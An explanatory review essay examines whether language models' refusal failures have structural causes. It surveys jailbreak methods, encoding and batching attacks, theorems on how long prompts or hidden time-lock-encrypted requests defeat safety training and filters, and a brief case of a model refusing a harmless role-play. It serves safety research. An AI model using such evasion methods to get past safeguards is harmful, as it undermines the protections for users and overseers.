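# Whether persistent harmful behaviour in language models has structural causes or comes from prompt-level weaknesses

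## What refusal failures are and what a structural cause would be

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The companies that offer such models to the public train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A refusal failure occurs when the model helps anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that attacks on models' safety measures succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. Users can sometimes get harmful output just by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

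Researchers disagree about why refusal failures persist. Some failures recur when someone rewords the request, trains the model differently or switches to another company's model. Some researchers think this suggests that the cause lies in how developers build and train the models. Critics respond that developers have left gaps they could close, or that the tests are misleading.

### How a model comes to refuse

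In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model a very large collection of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The result is called a base model. This training rewards accurate prediction of harmful and harmless text alike, so what a base model can write depends mostly on what the collection contained. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard test set. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests.

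Safety training follows. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model example answers. Developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a good answer y, mix in some harmful prompts whose "good answer" is a refusal, and adjust the weights θ to minimise the average over all pairs of

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π_θ is the probability that the model gives to token yₜ after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. This is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing work from 2023, reports that refusals often need to make up only about 5% of the examples for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

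Another form uses preference comparisons. The model gets two answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and one "rejected", and training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimization, a common version, trains on these pairs directly, without the separate scoring model that older methods needed (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). For refusal, the pairs can come from the model's own output. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled three answers to each harmful prompt. When these included both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, it marked the refusal as chosen and the unsafe answer as rejected.

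In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scoring system grades it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's earlier refusal training graded answers on whether the model had correctly refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement OpenAI used in GPT-5. One grader gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, another gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h × s. The reward is therefore zero for a clearly unsafe answer, however helpful, and low for a safe but unhelpful one.

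The full training sequence greatly reduced unsafe answers in the OLMo 3 model that Latif and colleagues tested, to 3.9% of SORRY-Bench requests. But more safety-relevant training does not necessarily mean fewer failures. The rate was 3.0% after training on example answers, rose after training on preference comparisons, and then fell partway back with reinforcement learning.

A model can refuse a request and still have the knowledge to answer it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal as a gate that safety training builds in front of capabilities that remain, but it also found that the training regroups the parameters behind harmful answers.

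The last layer is outside the model. A product such as ChatGPT combines one or more models with other software, which may include one filter for the user's input and another for the output. Refusal training and these filters make up the system's safeguards. A model can therefore fail to refuse without the user seeing it, because the output filter blocked the answer.

### Counting failures

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play, some encode it, and some translate it into a language that safety training barely covered. The most worrying ones can be reused for many different requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such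 as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

Somebody or something has to decide whether a given response counts as harmful. That is the judge: a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or quite often another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write it as a function J that takes a response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure (success from the attacker's side, that is). In the simplest test, with one response to each of n requests, the attack success rate is the average:

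attack success rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ J(responseᵢ; requestᵢ)

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the attack success rate usually measures the share of attack goals the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked, as its name suggests. A test that allows fifty tries per request will therefore produce a higher rate than one that allows a single try. Judges also make mistakes, and the automated judge in the FAR.AI study agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples.

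A refusal failure is a response that contains real harmful help which the developer trained the model to withhold. This is a narrower category than responses the judge scores as "1". It excludes answers to innocent questions in a test set, and it excludes a base model's answers, because nobody has trained that model to refuse anything.

### Where the cause could lie

There are four places to look, and each implies a different repair.

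One possible cause of a refusal failure is the wording of the prompt. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic material, but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious language. If wording alone explains the failure, it is a prompt-level weakness, and developers can repair it by adding the missing wordings to the safety training or to a filter. *Safety in Batches* (2026) reports a similar repair. Models that reliably refused a harmful question on its own would answer it in a batch with harmless ones, and preference training on batched prompts largely restored the refusals. The original failure therefore looks like a gap in what the safety training covered.

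Blocking one jailbreak format does not show that a model will resist the next. Developers train against the jailbreaks they know and attackers find new ones, a cycle that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a game of cat and mouse. Patching the wording that triggers a failure removes that failure, but new ones may keep appearing because of a deeper cause.

Safety training is the next candidate. If it is the cause, developers can keep the base model and change the training that follows. A successful fix would reduce failures across many wordings at once, including wordings that weren't used in training. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) points out that the refusal policy a model learns depends on the examples as well as on the training objective. A developer can fill gaps in the examples by adding the missing ones, but more examples of the same sort will help less if the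 objective itself produces the wrong policy.

If the cause lies in pretraining, neither of those repairs would remove it. On this account, the model has learned the harmful material, and safety training only makes the model less likely to produce it. The obvious remedy is to filter the training text beforehand, since a model cannot pass on instructions it never learned, however the request is worded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and errors are hard to avoid at that scale. The pretraining objective could also be a cause, separately from the data, but this is harder to test because someone would have to train a comparable model to do something other than predict text.

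The remaining possible cause is the architecture, the design of the network itself. Most leading models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of the input against each other. A transformer receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as a single sequence of tokens, which may make it hard to keep the two apart. If so, a model with a different design, trained the same way on the same text, should refuse requests that the transformer complies with. Few such comparisons are available because transformers are so dominant.

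A structural cause is one in the architecture, the training objective or the training procedure, which no rewording of the prompt removes. Coverage gaps are not structural in this sense, even when they are in the safety training. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) uses "structural" differently, to refer to the structure of the prompt, and covers failures that appear when the form of a request changes but its meaning stays the same. Those failures should be classed as wording problems, at least to begin with.

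This list leaves out filters because a good output filter stops harmful text whatever produced it, so its success doesn't help identify the cause. This matters in tests of commercial products, where the tester sees only what the complete system returns. If one company's product resists an attack and another's does not, the underlying models may be equally vulnerable and the difference may come from the filters.

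### What persistence shows

The usual argument for a structural cause is that if a failure persists after a factor changes, its cause must lie deeper than that factor.

If a model gives harmful help under two different wordings of a request, the failure does not require either specific wording. This does not show that the model would fail under other wordings, because the two may share a feature, such as an unusual format, that others lack. The model may also fail under each wording for a different reason, in which case there is no single persistent failure to explain.

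The same holds for training methods and architectures. These comparisons are further complicated because researchers who change one factor nearly always keep others fixed, often without mentioning it. Two models from rival companies may have learned from much the same web pages, and their developers may have used the same public collection of refusal examples. The tester will almost certainly have given both models the same requests and had the same judge assess the answers. Any of these shared factors could produce the same failure in both models, but only some of them are related to how the models work.

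Evidence from removal is stronger, but it can show only that something is necessary for a behaviour, not that it is sufficient. Orgad and colleagues deleted a tiny set of parameters from several models and found that harmful answers dropped sharply. They conclude that those parameters are necessary for the behaviour but don't call them sufficient, since a model that keeps only those parameters collapses. Similarly, if a new training method removes a failure, something about the old method was necessary for that failure in that model, though the pretraining data may have been necessary too.

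Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of safety training by comparing two versions of one model that had the same architecture, pretraining text and later training apart from the safety training. The version trained with the new reward was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on plainly malicious ones. OpenAI's released models o3 and GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, but they also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so that comparison alone would be much weaker evidence. Latif and colleagues give the same warning about their comparison of two OLMo 3 branches, which start from one base model and then diverge in both data and objectives.

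### An invented example

An experiment could test all eight combinations of two wordings (a plain request and a disguised one), two methods of safety training (example answers and preference comparisons) and two architectures, A and B, and measure the attack success rate for each. All the figures in this table are invented, and the last three columns show three ways the experiment might turn out.

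| Wording | Safety training | Architecture | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Examples | A | 4% | 46% | 41% |
| Plain | Examples | B | 6% | 49% | 39% |
| Plain | Preferences | A | 3% | 7% | 40% |
| Plain | Preferences | B | 5% | 6% | 42% |
| Disguised | Examples | A | 61% | 51% | 40% |
| Disguised | Examples | B | 58% | 47% | 41% |
| Disguised | Preferences | A | 60% | 8% | 39% |
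| Disguised | Preferences | B | 63% | 5% | 42% |

Outcome 1 suggests that the wording of requests causes the failures. The average rate is 4.5% for plain requests and 60.5% for disguised ones, and neither of the other factors changes the rate by more than one percentage point. A developer seeing this would add disguised requests to the training data and test again, preferably with disguises not included in the new data.

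In outcome 2, the result depends heavily on the training method and hardly at all on the wording. The average is 48% with example answers and 6.5% with preference comparisons. If both methods used the same prompts, the method is the likely cause of the difference.

People tend to over-read outcome 3, in which the rate stays near 40% whatever anyone changes. The cause could be something fundamental, such as the objective of predicting text, which both architectures share. But both may also have learned from the same text, and both training methods may have drawn on one set of safety examples that leaves out certain kinds of request. The failure would then be a coverage gap that only looks universal. It is also possible that four in ten of the test requests are harmless and the models were right to answer them, or that the judge mistakes long, vague replies for help. The table isn't enough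 to tell these explanations apart. Someone would have to replace the safety examples, then the test set, then the judge, and see which replacement changes the rate.

Actual results across models and training methods are less clear-cut. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) with three methods each and tested the nine resulting models on 2,000 adversarial prompts. When the models were trained on plain example answers, the attack success rate was 47.8% for Llama, 44.2% for Gemma and 35.3% for Qwen. Adding reasoning to the example answers made little difference for Llama and Qwen but lowered Gemma's rate to 38.6%. A form of preference training lowered the rates to 21.8% for Llama, 3.4% for Gemma and 18.8% for Qwen.

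This resembles outcome 2, except that the same method did far more for Gemma than for the others, so method and model evidently interact. The preference runs also used a different set of prompts because they needed paired answers, with 11,179 prompts against 20,000 for the other methods. Some of the gain could therefore come from the data. All three models are transformers, all nine trained versions learned from prompts in the public safety collection BeaverTails, and one automated judge scored every answer on the adversarial prompts. Any of these shared features could contribute to the failures that remain in every combination of model and method.

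### Four views

The dispute has four main positions, which differ most over how to read a result like outcome 3. The first is that language models cannot be made fully safe, even in principle. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) supports this with a proof that, within its framework, if training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. A more modest structural view is that today's safety training changes too little of the model, chiefly the first few tokens of its answer, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues instead that developers have left fixable gaps, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. The fourth view is that many reported failures come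 from the tests. It is based on the argument by Chouldechova and colleagues that published success rates often compare unlike quantities or fail to measure safety at all.

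## The view that language models cannot be made fully safe in principle

The argument that language models cannot be made fully safe starts with the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. The usual formula for computing them never returns exactly zero, so safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely but not impossible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such training support-preserving because every output that was possible before the training remains possible afterwards.

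This complaint is weak on its own, because an attacker can't use a probability of one in a trillion trillion. The theoretical case also needs a way to make a tiny probability large, or a reason the developer can't catch the attempt. Four results from 2023 to 2026 are meant to provide one or the other.

### How a prompt can raise a small probability

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* treats a language model P as a mixture of two text generators. One, P₋, behaves badly and has weight α. The other, P₊, behaves well and has the remaining weight:

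P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The split makes some sense because a pretrained model imitates text from many sources, some of them harmful. One can sort these sources into two groups and let each group define a component. The weight of the harmful component before any prompt is α, and safety training makes it small.

The framework assumes a function B that scores any sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some quality, such as politeness. The behaviour expectation after a prompt s, written B_P(s), is the average score of the model's next sentence. A well-aligned model starts near +1. The bad component scores γ or lower on average, where γ is negative, and an attack succeeds when the prompt brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, where ε is a small margin.

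The argument also requires the two components to be distinguishable, as measured by β. When the bad component writes text, the logarithm of the ratio between the next sentence's probability under the bad component and its probability under the good one must average more than β, however long the text already is. With β = 1, a typical further sentence is about 2.7 times as likely under the bad component as under the good one.

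The proof is close to ordinary Bayesian updating. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad component against the good one are

α P₋(s) : (1 − α) P₊(s)

so a prompt that is much more probable under the bad component shifts weight towards it. Suppose that α is one in a million and β = 1. The odds begin at about one to a million, and each sentence of typical bad text multiplies them by about 2.7. After 14 sentences they are roughly even, and after 18 they are better than 40 to 1 in favour of the bad component. From then on the whole model writes much as the bad component would. At least one sequence of sentences must do as well as the average, so some prompt of length (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) misaligns the model.

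A result about one prompt somewhere would be easy to dismiss. Theorem 5, in an appendix, is stronger because it covers most of the prompts that one could draw from the bad component. It needs one more number, σ, which limits how much the log ratio varies (its variance is less than σ² per sentence). A prompt from the bad component then misaligns the model with probability at least 1 − δ if its length exceeds both

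(2/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)  and  4σ²/(β²δ)

The logarithms are natural ones, and the unit of length is the sentence, not the word or token.

With the values β = 1, ε = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, invented to keep the arithmetic easy, the second expression is 4 × 0.25 / 0.1 = 10 sentences whatever α is, so the first expression determines the result.

| Weight of the bad component (α) | log 1/α | Sentences after which some prompt works | Sentences after which at least 90% of sampled prompts work |
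|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6.9 | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 17.5 | 35.0 |
| One in a million million | 27.6 | 31.3 | 62.6 |

Making the bad component a million times rarer raises the prompt length an attacker needs from about 35 sentences to about 63. This should worry developers, because they have to reduce α by a huge factor to add a fixed number of sentences, and the attacker can supply those by writing another page of text.

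The framework also covers some common defences. A system prompt that sets out good behaviour helps, but the attacker can outweigh it with text proportional to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the attacker must also outweigh the model's own refusals, which count as good text. Picking the best of n answers adds (log n)/β sentences to the text the attacker needs, so choosing from a thousand answers at β = 1 adds about seven. This last theorem assumes that the system must return one of the n answers, so it does not cover a filter that may return none.

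The paper tests the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model that Meta released in 2023. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so the researchers made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy on statements that display the bad behaviour. They gave the original model prompts generated by the stand-in, and it began to display the behaviour after roughly three sentences, close to what their fitted curve implied. Their measurements gave β = 20 and σ² = 50, and they estimated log 1/α at between 18 and 30 for the models and behaviours they studied. With those numbers, and ε and δ at 0.1 as before, Theorem 5 requires a prompt of about five sentences, so the bound is relevant to short prompts as well as enormous ones.

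They also found that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the pretrained one. The paper conjectures that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompts needed to elicit it. In the invented example, if training cut α from one in a million to one in a trillion but raised β from 1 to 5, the required length would fall from 35 sentences to about 13.

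These results are hard to apply directly to refusal failures. The experiments tested "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", which a model can display in a single sentence. In a refusal failure, the model must give real harmful help, which usually takes many correct sentences in a row, but the framework scores only the next sentence. A model that has adopted a nasty tone may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, or may not know how.

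The assumptions about the bad component are also strong. It has to behave badly after every possible prompt and stay distinguishable from the good component as the text grows. The second condition can be relaxed to let the difference shrink slowly, but this changes the length formula. The guaranteed prompts consist of text that the bad component would write, so they tend to look bad, and a modest input filter might well catch 35 sentences of such text.

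Finally, the theorem has much less force against a model that never learned the harmful material. Such a model still gives the correct instructions some probability, as it does any string, but log 1/α could then be in the thousands. Since the prompts come from the component that knows the material, the attacker would in effect have to supply the information they were trying to obtain.

### Refusal that depends on more than harmful meaning

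The mixture framework does not describe how the network computes its probabilities. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) examine the network's layers to try to explain how a request can keep its harmful meaning without triggering a refusal.

A model converts each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, an embedding, and from there on works only with numbers. Chen and colleagues therefore picture a jailbreak as a path, along which the numbers of a refused prompt change gradually into those of the jailbreak. At any point X on the path, some small changes alter the harmful meaning that the model finds in the request, and others leave it alone. Now take the direction of change that moves the model fastest from refusing to answering, and remove everything in it that affects the meaning. What remains is a refusal-escape direction:

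R(X) = P⊥( J(X)* Y )

Y is a direction in the model's final internal state that separates answering from refusing. J(X)* traces Y back through the layers to the input, and P⊥ removes the part of the result that affects harmful meaning.

In an invented example with three numbers, suppose the direction that moves a model fastest towards answering is (2, 1, 0), and only the first number affects harmful meaning. Removing that part leaves (0, 1, 0). Raising the second number by 0.1 then moves the model 0.1 towards answering without changing the request's harmful meaning. If refusal depended only on harmful meaning, the remainder would be (0, 0, 0), and this kind of attack could not move the model towards answering.

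The paper then works out where the remainder comes from. A typical transformer repeats the same few operations in every layer. Besides attention, these are normalization, which rescales the numbers, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Residual connections add the input of each block back to its output. Chen and colleagues trace harmful meaning forwards through these operations and the answer-or-refuse direction backwards, and record at each operation how much of the backward signal fails to line up with the meaning. The pieces add up exactly:

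R = S_normalization + S_residual + S_attention + S_feed-forward + S_terminal

The terminal piece is a mismatch at the end of the network, where part of the direction that separates answering from refusing is unrelated to harmful meaning. The other pieces enter earlier in the network.

The sum's exactness is not very remarkable, since the chain rule gives such a sum for any differentiable network with these parts. The more interesting claim is that training can't directly set the normalization, residual and terminal pieces to zero. They vanish only when the surrounding computation meets certain exact conditions, and otherwise they are nonzero practically everywhere. Attention and the feed-forward networks therefore have to cancel them, and the model needs those same parts to answer harmless requests.

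This can be proved using a property of analytic functions, which are very smooth functions that a power series describes around each point. If two analytic functions agree exactly on a small open region, they agree on the whole connected region where both are defined. Cancelling the refusal-escape directions exactly around harmful prompts therefore also fixes what attention and the feed-forward networks do around harmless ones. If good answers to harmless requests require these components to behave differently, no setting of the weights can both cancel the directions exactly and give good answers, so there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

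The trade-off holds only under that condition. Chen and colleagues do not prove the condition for every concrete model, although they regard the alternative as very restrictive. They also accept that a developer may not need exact cancellation, which makes the theorem much less relevant in practice. An analytic function that is exactly zero on an interval must be zero everywhere, but one that is very nearly zero there can do almost anything elsewhere. For example, x²⁰ is analytic and stays below one in a million between −0.5 and 0.5, but it is about 3,325 at x = 1.5. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that makes its refusal-escape directions tiny around harmful prompts and loses little usefulness.

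The result is also local: it describes only very small changes around one input, whereas a jailbreak may change the prompt a great deal. It treats the input as continuous, but prompts consist of discrete tokens, and nearly all of the points between two prompts correspond to no text. It also assumes that, near each input, only a limited set of directions affects how the model represents harmful meaning, and that any small change at right angles to them leaves that meaning unchanged. Chen and colleagues allow that the meaning may depend on more complicated structure. If it does, a path could follow "safe" directions all the way and still arrive at a different request.

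The experiments cover five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and five published attack methods. Each combination of model and attack was tested on 100 pairs, each made up of a refused prompt and a successful jailbreak. On many of the paths, the model gave a harmful answer within the first 5% of the path's length. Refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the local movement towards answering, and the terminal piece pointed that way most consistently.

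This fits the theory, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The researchers had no independent measure of harmful meaning. For each pair, they took the single direction to which the refusal decision was most sensitive in the original prompt and counted everything at right angles to it as preserving the meaning. A fifty-token prompt in a model with 4,096 numbers per token has more than 200,000 dimensions, and removing one of them will often remove very little. Chen and colleagues say future work should compare successful jailbreaks with failed attempts and with harmless changes to a prompt. Until someone does, it is unclear how much the high share has to do with jailbreaks.

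### Filters that cannot keep up

Putting a fast filter in front of a model can't always block the prompts that still cause failures after training. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a way of generating adversarial prompts for it, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

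In the proof, an adversary hides a harmful request in the random choices used to write an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes prompts picks its words partly at random, and anyone who has the program can work out those choices from the prompt. Because encrypted text also looks random, the adversary can use an encrypted request in place of the random choices, and the resulting prompt reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the choices, decrypts the request and carries it out.

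The key to the encryption is the solution of a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. The version in the proof involves repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by some n. With n = 77 and a starting value of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. The exponent after ten squarings is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With enormous primes and a great many squarings, only the person who chose the primes has the shortcut. The model has enough time to do the squaring the slow way, but the filter has to finish too soon to do so.

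Nobody has proved that this squaring is as slow as it seems, but cryptographers have relied on that assumption for decades. Ball and colleagues also give versions of the attack in which the attacker shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key. These versions defeat any filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters more powerful than the model.

However, nobody trains a model to extract encrypted instructions from the word choices in its prompts. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but they point out that cryptographers have repeatedly seen weaknesses that looked artificial turn into real attacks, such as the theft of over 60 million dollars from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. These precedents are a fair warning against overconfidence in filters, but they aren't evidence that any current model has the weakness.

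The gap in computing power is more realistic. Companies run filters on many messages, so they have good reason to keep them cheap, and a large model can understand a roundabout or encoded request that a small filter can't. But a developer can narrow the gap by paying for a stronger filter or by letting the filter read the model's internal activations. The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as strong as the model, and none of the results covers a filter with access to the model's internals.

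In the proof of the main theorem, the model returns its harmful output in plain text, where a second filter could read it. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, but that proof constructs the definition of harm along with the model, so that an output counts as harmful because of a puzzle hidden inside it. This definition may fit their example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients, but it fits weapon instructions much less well, because someone has to be able to read and follow them. Ball and colleagues also say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

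This result can't be combined with the mixture theorem to prove that models have failures that training can't remove and filters can't catch. The prompts that the mixture theorem guarantees are long stretches of bad text, which a filter has a good chance of detecting. Ball and colleagues' prompts get past the filter, but only a model with a built-in decoder responds to them. Neither proof yields a prompt that both evades the filter and makes an ordinary model fail. Ball and colleagues also conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, so their work is an awkward source of support for the view that training can't provide it.

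### Infinitely many blocked prompts

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the broadest claim, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy on any kind of AI system, present or future. The argument, which has serious problems, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

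Its first proposition is that the set of adversarial prompts is infinite. If the set were finite, it would have a longest member, and adding harmless text to that prompt would give a longer adversarial prompt, which is a contradiction. This argument assumes that at least one adversarial prompt exists. A bigger problem is that Vassilev defines the set as the prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. The proposition therefore shows, at most, that a policy blocks infinitely many prompts, not that any get through.

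Even an infinite number of cases would not prove much here, because they could still be rare. There are infinitely many multiples of a billion, but they make up only one in a billion whole numbers.

The main theorem is that for any procedure that verifies proofs, there is some truth about the blocked prompts that it can't verify. This truth has the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt, so it is about how far the prompt can be compressed. The proof follows a known version of Gödel's theorem. A short program that searched for a proof of such a statement and then printed x would itself be a short program that outputs x, so the search can never succeed. The theorem doesn't concern whether x is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without proving how compressible it is.

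The theorem doesn't imply that every policy it covers can be evaded. A policy that blocks every prompt would be useless as a product, but it is a counterexample. The theorem applies to it in full, because the set of blocked prompts is infinite and the checker can't determine how compressible all of them are, yet no jailbreak gets past it.

Vassilev adds a version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. In one of the two cases in that proof, the statement about x is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's inability to prove it as satisfying the theorem. But this case doesn't show that any true statement is unprovable.

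The conclusion could still be right for other reasons. Vassilev lists many real ways in which ambiguous language defeats filters, but these are observations about language and existing filters, and the Gödel argument doesn't strengthen them. The practical advice is also milder than the theorem. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't give attackers a method, and that adding newly found prompts to the policy makes their task harder, which is roughly what people who patch known jailbreaks already believe.

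### From existence to cost

Even if every model anyone ever deploys had at least one input that made it fail, that would explain little about the failures people see.

An attacker who tries random prompts at one cent each would spend an average of 50 cents per success if one prompt in fifty works, $10,000 if one in a million works, and $10 billion if one in a trillion works. Some prompt works in all three cases, but a developer would treat the 50-cent case as an emergency and the $10 billion case as solved.

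Security engineers depend on the difference between an input existing and an attacker being able to find it. Every account with a password has an input that opens it, but the password still protects the account if it is hard to guess. Ball and colleagues' proof depends on the same difference. The time-lock puzzle has a solution, and their filter fails only because finding that solution takes too long.

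However, attackers don't search at random, and the in-principle view's best reply rests on the mixture theorem (Theorem 5). It shows that most prompts drawn from a badly behaved model's text will work once they are long enough, so an attacker knows where to look. But the attacker needs a good imitation of the bad component. For Llama 2, the researchers could fine-tune a copy because Meta publishes the weights. An attacker who faces a closed model has to imitate the bad component with some other model and hope that the prompts carry over.

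Dutt and colleagues looked for a lower limit on harm in practice. They put several kinds of filter around a range of current models, gave the models adversarial prompts, and let the filters make more and more queries. The rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero, at what they call a harm floor. This doesn't confirm the theory, which doesn't predict a visible floor. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to some prompt are harmful, and that a perfect filter picks the safest of ten independent answers. All ten will be harmful about six times in a million, which is above zero but too rare to detect in an experiment of ordinary size.

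A floor on a chart therefore needs another explanation. A few prompts may get harmful answers nearly every time, or the filters may fail to detect harm. The scoring might also produce the floor, because the study identified harm by keywords, and that method can flag a refusal for mentioning the wrong word.

Another weakness is that the theorems apply too broadly to explain why models differ. If the assumptions of the mixture theorem hold at all widely, they hold both for a model that fails on 3% of adversarial prompts and for one that fails on 48%, which is about the range that Nguyen and colleagues found across their nine trained models. Something else must explain the difference in failure rates. A developer who reduces the rate from 48% to 3% has removed most of the failures, even though the theorem still applies.

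The mixture theorem identifies one structural cause of persistent harmful behaviour, which is training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it. If the theorem applies, such training can't guarantee refusal. A guarantee matters when a single success could do terrible damage and the attacker can keep trying, because a low failure rate is then not very reassuring. But without a guarantee, failures could be common and easy to find or so rare that nobody ever finds one.

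Experiments could at least test whether the mixture theorem applies to real models. In the worked example, each thousandfold reduction in α adds only about 14 sentences to the length at which most sampled prompts succeed. Researchers could train a series of models in which some harmful behaviour gets steadily rarer, estimate β and σ for each, and sample prompts as the theorem specifies. The formula gives an upper limit on that length, so if most of the prompts kept failing well beyond it, the theorem's assumptions would be false for those models.

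## The view that safety training changes too little of the model

The mixture theorem can't explain why some safety-trained models fail far more often than others, but differences in their training might. On this view, refusal failures still have a structural cause, but a different training procedure could remove it.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that refusal failures have two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. A hypothetical recipe assistant can illustrate both.

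Training can give a model competing objectives. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to respect any length limit the user sets, and also to add a warning to every recipe with raw egg. If a user asks for a mayonnaise recipe in at most eight words, the recipe and the warning won't both fit, so the assistant has to break one of these rules, and it may well drop the warning.

Now suppose all the developer's raw-egg examples were in English. The assistant learned Welsh in pretraining, so it can write the recipe in Welsh, but it may leave out the warning. This is called mismatched generalisation, where a model's skills extend to cases that its safety training does not reach.

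In a real model, the competing objectives are predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training formula. The reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI model they say GPT-4 was based on, rewarded good answers but also penalised the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour and for getting worse at predicting pretraining text. If the formula trades safety against these other goals, a bigger model or more data won't remove the conflict.

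They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts from the two companies' own safety testing. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude none. For every prompt, at least one of 28 jailbreak methods worked on each model. The researchers also tried the three strongest methods on 317 prompts they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these prompts for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking whether it was correct.

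The controlled comparisons are better evidence for the explanation than these rates, since an attack can work for reasons its designer didn't think of. One method required GPT-4 to follow style rules that clash with the usual phrasing of a refusal, and it worked on 25% of the prompts. When the researchers reversed the rules, it worked on none. Another comparison supports mismatched generalisation: the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand encoded requests, whereas GPT-4 understood them and gave harmful answers to about a third.

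Claude v1.3 also refused every role-play jailbreak, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them. This can support either side, because Anthropic fixed one weakness completely, but other jailbreaks still worked and the model even refused a harmless role-play request.

Mismatched generalisation is hard to classify for the same reason. If the safety examples lack a particular encoding, that is a coverage gap, and a developer can add examples that use it. The cause is structural only if safety keeps generalising less widely than skill, whatever the developer adds. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) gives some reason to think it might. In its experiments, students learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in flying a simulated quadcopter and in handling customer records with a language model. Both groups learned the training tasks about equally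 well, but students with safe teachers were considerably worse at carrying their teacher's behaviour over to new tasks.

The argument from competing objectives has held up less well, because developers have changed the objectives. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies safety by helpfulness. The trade-off in the 2023 formula was therefore partly a design choice, although following instructions and refusing still compete. The two causes remain a standard explanation, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from them.

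### A change concentrated in the first few tokens

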